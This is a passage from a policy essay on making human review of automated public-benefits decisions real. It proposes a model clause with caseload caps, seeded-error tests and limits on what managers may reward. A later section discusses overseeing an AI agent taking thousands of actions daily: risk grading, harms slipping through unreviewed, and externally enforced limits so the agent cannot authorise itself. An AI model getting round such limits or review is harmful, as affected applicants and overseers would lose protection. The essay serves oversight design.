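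The 11.6% figure compares raw counts. After allowing for the volume of freight and the number of carriers, Scott and colleagues conclude only that crashes did not fall and may have risen. The University of Arkansas' *new research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* summarises the published study, which drew on four million inspections and used eight large carriers as a control group. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours limits and 26% more violations for unsafe driving. The study covers less than nine months under the new rule, but Elking (2022) compared road deaths before and after the rule and also found no reduction. Neither study tested whether limiting hours is useful, because the limits already existed and the rule changed only how hours were recorded.

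Some carriers found ways around the devices. An underground industry offers to alter electronic logs, according to FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters*. The regulator removed 38 devices from its approved list in 2025, over 80% more than the year before, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). In November 2026 it removed a record 133 at once, according to Lockridge (2026) in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*. Carriers cited for tampering had a crash rate nearly 56% higher than others, according to Garner-Bunch (2026) in *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*, though tampering may not explain the whole difference, since a company that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes. Carriers can also avoid the devices legally by using trucks from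 before the 2000 model year, which are exempt. The regulator has affirmed that exemption, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026).

Karen Levy, author of a book on trucker surveillance, thinks regulators should address the root causes of fatigue. In FreightWaves' *Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance*, she says electronic logging devices may be only a "Band-Aid". Pay may be the main difference between the truckers and the nurses. A nurse on a fixed wage earns the same with five patients as with eight, so the patient-to-nurse ratio relieved the pressure on her. The trucker still needed the same income under the hours limit, and stricter recording pushed him to make up the lost income on the road.

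If a law capped Dana at 17 cases a day but her manager still judged her by cases closed per hour, she might, like the trucker, save time in ways the law did not measure, such as by no longer calling applicants about unclear documents. A cap therefore has to come with limits on what the manager rewards and some test of whether reviewers catch errors.

### What the current proposals add

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 assume that appointing a reviewer is not enough. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on public benefits for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, is the most specific of them about staffing. It recommends that staff and review time grow with the caseload, that agencies not reward speed, and that they be able to return quickly to a process run entirely by people. It also recommends that an agency that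 falls behind with its reviews consider presuming that waiting applicants qualify. The agency, which can hire more staff, would then bear the consequences of understaffing instead of the applicants, who can do nothing about it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call for "minimum review budgets" in safety-critical decisions. They also want a named person to be responsible for the safety of the whole system, and failure thresholds at which the organisation has to stop or roll back the system. Their indicators of real review include the average time per case and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. The article is a perspective piece without new data, and it doesn't say how large a review budget should be.

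Other proposals deal with errors that no single reviewer can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone like Dana corrects single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people study results across many cases and have the software retrained or the work reorganised. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces the law and the contract. People in one layer can pass a problem to another, so when Dana finds a third misread payslip in a week, the problem should reach someone who can get the scanner fixed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give a similar example, in which software regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They want senior staff to correct the software instead of leaving caseworkers to adjust each decision.

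Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording, for each layer, what people monitor, how often, and what they can do about it. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. These trials suggest that the template helps organisations ask useful questions, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that fill it in make fewer errors.

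The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on false assumptions, including the beliefs that a reviewer has real authority to disagree and that human review can make up for a poor system. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but a legislator could use its suggestion that, where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and provide oversight to match.

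The paper also recommends regular outside audits and describes Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Laux would require a written justification for each system, decisions by more than one person, and limited terms for supervisors. A city could sensibly rotate its auditors, but if it rotated officers like Dana, it would lose their knowledge of payslips.

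In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues argue that organisations can achieve effective oversight only by revising it repeatedly. They say that, to find out whether oversight works, organisations should measure how often people detect and correct errors, compare different designs, and change the arrangement in response.

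The seminar, the framework and the EDPS paper agree on many points, partly because Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at the seminar and all three draw on a 2024 article by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, including Langer. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among three separate investigations would be. None of the proposals states a maximum caseload or a minimum detection rate, so a regulator could not yet enforce them.

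### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration for decisions like those in Dana's office. It is not taken from any law, and its numbers are starting points for debate.

1. **Caseload.** Each year an outside body times trained reviewers on a random sample of files that includes seeded errors. The *review time* is the average time per file they need to catch at least 80% of those errors. The deployer may not give a reviewer more cases in a day than 85% of her working time, divided by the review time, allows.
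2. **Shortage.** No output takes effect until a reviewer has decided the case. The system may issue outputs only as fast as the reviewers at work can decide them under paragraph 1, and must stop if there are none. An applicant who has waited 20 working days receives provisional support until a reviewer decides.
3. **Equal effort.** Approving an output and overriding it require the same steps, reasons and signatures.
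4. **Protection.** The deployer may not set targets for speed, agreement or overrides. It may not penalise a reviewer for an honest, reasoned override, even if the override proves wrong.
5. **Results.** Each year an outside body places at least 400 seeded errors among the real cases, including errors that the system failed to flag, and as many correct outputs. Reviewers must catch at least 70% of the errors and wrongly override no more than 1% of the correct outputs. A deployer that fails must cut caseloads by a quarter and repeat the test within three months. If it fails again, it must stop using the system.
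6. **Observation.** Each year someone outside the reviewers' chain of command observes at least five working days, some of them busy, and reports where practice differs from procedure and why. The deployer must publish its response within 60 days. It may not use the observations to discipline reviewers.
7. **Consequences.** A person who challenges a decision may see the reviewer's caseload for that day and how long the file was open. If the deployer breaches paragraphs 1 to 6, the law treats its decisions as solely automated.

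If a proper review takes Dana 20 minutes and she works 420 minutes a day, her limit is

0.85 × 420 / 20 = 17.85,

or 17 cases. The city would need about three and a half officers for the sixty cases she handles now. That is expensive, and since most of the saving came from leaving files closed, the city might give up the software. A legislator should accept that result.

Both managers and officers could distort the timing study. A manager would want to time the quickest officer on the shortest files, and officers who know the study's purpose might read slowly. The study addresses the first problem by including seeded errors and counting only the time in which people find most of them. Slow reading is harder to prevent, although the outside body could compare the study's times with those on ordinary days.

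Paragraph 5 requires 400 seeded errors because a weak office could easily pass a smaller test. Suppose an office fails only if the 95% margin around its result lies entirely below 70%, so that chance can't reasonably explain the shortfall. With 100 errors, it fails if it catches 60 or fewer, so an office whose true detection rate is 60% passes almost half the time. With 400, it fails if it catches 261 or fewer, and the same office passes less than one time in fifty. At 20 minutes each, the 400 errors take 133 hours of review a year, and the correct outputs take another 133. A small office could not spare that much time alone, but several could share a test if they used the same software and worked in the same way.

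### Twice the applications

Six officers can decide 102 cases a day under the clause. If applications double from 100 a day to 200, the officers still decide 102, and the other 98 join a visible queue, much as Naito proposed.

After 20 working days the city has to start paying. Suppose provisional support costs 500 euros a month and 30% of applicants turn out to be ineligible. About 29 of each day's 98 extra applicants would then receive money they weren't entitled to, which would cost the city roughly 14,700 euros for every month their cases wait. Six more officers, at 200 euros a day each, would clear the extra cases for 1,200 euros a day. This gives the finance director a strong reason to hire, though recruiting and training will take months, and the city may never recover some of the payments.

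This arrangement depends on having a default that is safe for a while. Housing support has such a default, because a few mistaken payments do limited harm, but a child abuse hotline does not. Treating every waiting report as serious would spread investigators across too many homes, and treating none as serious could leave a child in danger. The drafters would have to name a default for each use, as the EU AI Act's "safe state" already implies. Where no default is safe, the only remedy is a reserve of trained people who can help work through the queue.

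### Errors that become very rare

Suppose the provider improves the software until it is wrong in one case in a thousand. At 100 cases a day and 220 working days, the office handles 22,000 cases a year, and the software gets 22 of them wrong. Reviewers who just meet the standard in paragraph 5 catch about 15 of those errors. They may also wrongly override up to 1% of the correct outputs, which is about 220. If they override that many, the office complies fully with the standard but makes more wrong decisions than if it had accepted every output.

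Reviewing every case reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

*e* / (1 − *e*) > *f* / *d*,

where, as before, *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of wrongful overrides. With *d* at 70% and *f* at 1%, the software has to be wrong in more than about 1.4% of cases. If reviewers wrongly override only one correct output in a thousand, the threshold falls to about 0.14%. A legislator might also count some errors as worse than others. Refusing an eligible family does more harm than paying an ineligible one, so review could be worthwhile below these thresholds if most overrides favour applicants.

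The seeded errors would also outnumber the real ones by 400 to 22, so about 19 of every 20 errors an officer came across would be planted. This might keep her alert, but she might also come to treat each error she found as part of a game.

The clause should therefore let the office review a sample if an outside test shows that reviewing every case adds more errors than it removes. Any applicant should still be able to demand a full review, and someone should watch the totals for sudden changes. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, but warns that sampling finds errors only after decisions have taken effect and doesn't protect people outside the sample. Reviewers could check a larger share of cases from groups for whom the software is less reliable.

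### A manager who wants speed

Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Paragraph 4 would have forbidden those targets, and the test in paragraph 5 might have exposed their effect on review.

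Managers can also make reviewers work faster without setting a target. Dana's manager could praise whoever finishes first, or give the dull cases to whoever finishes last. He could also count two colleagues as reviewers even though they spend half the day answering telephones. Paragraph 1 limits each person's cases by their working time, so it should state that only time available for review counts. To include the telephone hours, he would then have to falsify a record, which is riskier for him than stretching a vague word like "support". The trucking evidence suggests that stricter records would stop many such evasions, but not all.

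Protecting reviewers from penalties when they disagree may have limited effect. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A ban on penalties won't change what reviewers do if they already share their employer's aims.

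The clause is weakest when a manager's superiors want the same thing as the manager. An observer's report can embarrass the city, and an applicant's lawyer can use the figures in paragraph 7, but someone outside the city has to check the timing study and the tests. Colorado's legislature allowed for the equivalent of two-fifths of a full-time employee to implement its Act in the first year. A regulator with that little staff could not administer this clause for even one large city.

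### An agent that takes thousands of actions

Suppose the city next buys an agent that answers letters, requests missing documents, updates records and schedules payments, and takes 5,000 actions a day. If checking each action takes two minutes, checking them all would take 10,000 minutes a day. At 357 minutes of review a day per person, the city would need 28 reviewers. With a single reviewer, paragraph 2 would slow the agent to 178 actions a day, and the city would have little reason to keep it. If the city ignored the clause, the reviewer would have about four seconds per action.

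Kasneci and Kasneci propose grading actions by risk. The agent takes low-risk actions without asking, a person confirms medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones need an independent check. Suppose 4,900 of the 5,000 actions are low-risk, 92 are medium-risk and take two minutes each, and eight are high-risk and take two people ten minutes each. Review then takes 344 minutes of staff time a day, about one person's work.

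Oversight now depends on how actions are graded for risk. If one in a thousand actions graded low-risk is harmful, about five harmful actions a day go through without anyone seeing them. Many small actions can also add up to harm. An agent that moves one family's payment by a day does little damage, but if it moves 3,000 payments past the date when rent is due, some of those families may lose their homes. A reviewer checking each change separately would approve them all.

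Gaube and colleagues say that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several agents interact, and that such systems may need built-in limits before deployment. For the city's agent, these could include a daily ceiling on payments it may change, no power to delete records, and a delay during which staff can reverse its actions. Kasneci and Kasneci add that something outside the model should enforce the limits, so that the agent can't authorise its own actions. The reviewer would approve the limits and the agent's plan for the day, then investigate anything unusual. An office could test her with a simulated agent that made planned mistakes, but a detection rate for single outputs would no longer measure how well she does her job.

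### When the decision should not rest on a reviewer

Some decisions should not depend on a reviewer, even where the clause is in force. A reviewer adds little if she sees only what the software saw and judges it no better than the software did. The law should then require good tests of the software and give people a way to supply new evidence. Decisions also should not depend on a reviewer if the harm happens faster than she can act, or if she can check an output only by causing the harm, as the London officers did when they stopped people to find out who they were. In those cases the law has to limit what the system may do.

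Other uses are wrong even when the software is accurate. Green would ban those, and giving reviewers better pay and longer breaks would not resolve that objection.

In an office like Dana's, the difficulty is mostly money. If the city can't pay for 20 minutes per file, it can't give applicants a real review, and it should not be able to claim one. It could let the software decide the simplest cases openly, with the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. It could also reverse the order of work, so that officers decide each case from the documents and the software then flags any payslip that doesn't match the decision. The officers would still need time to read the file, but the city could no longer use a score to hide a shortage of time.
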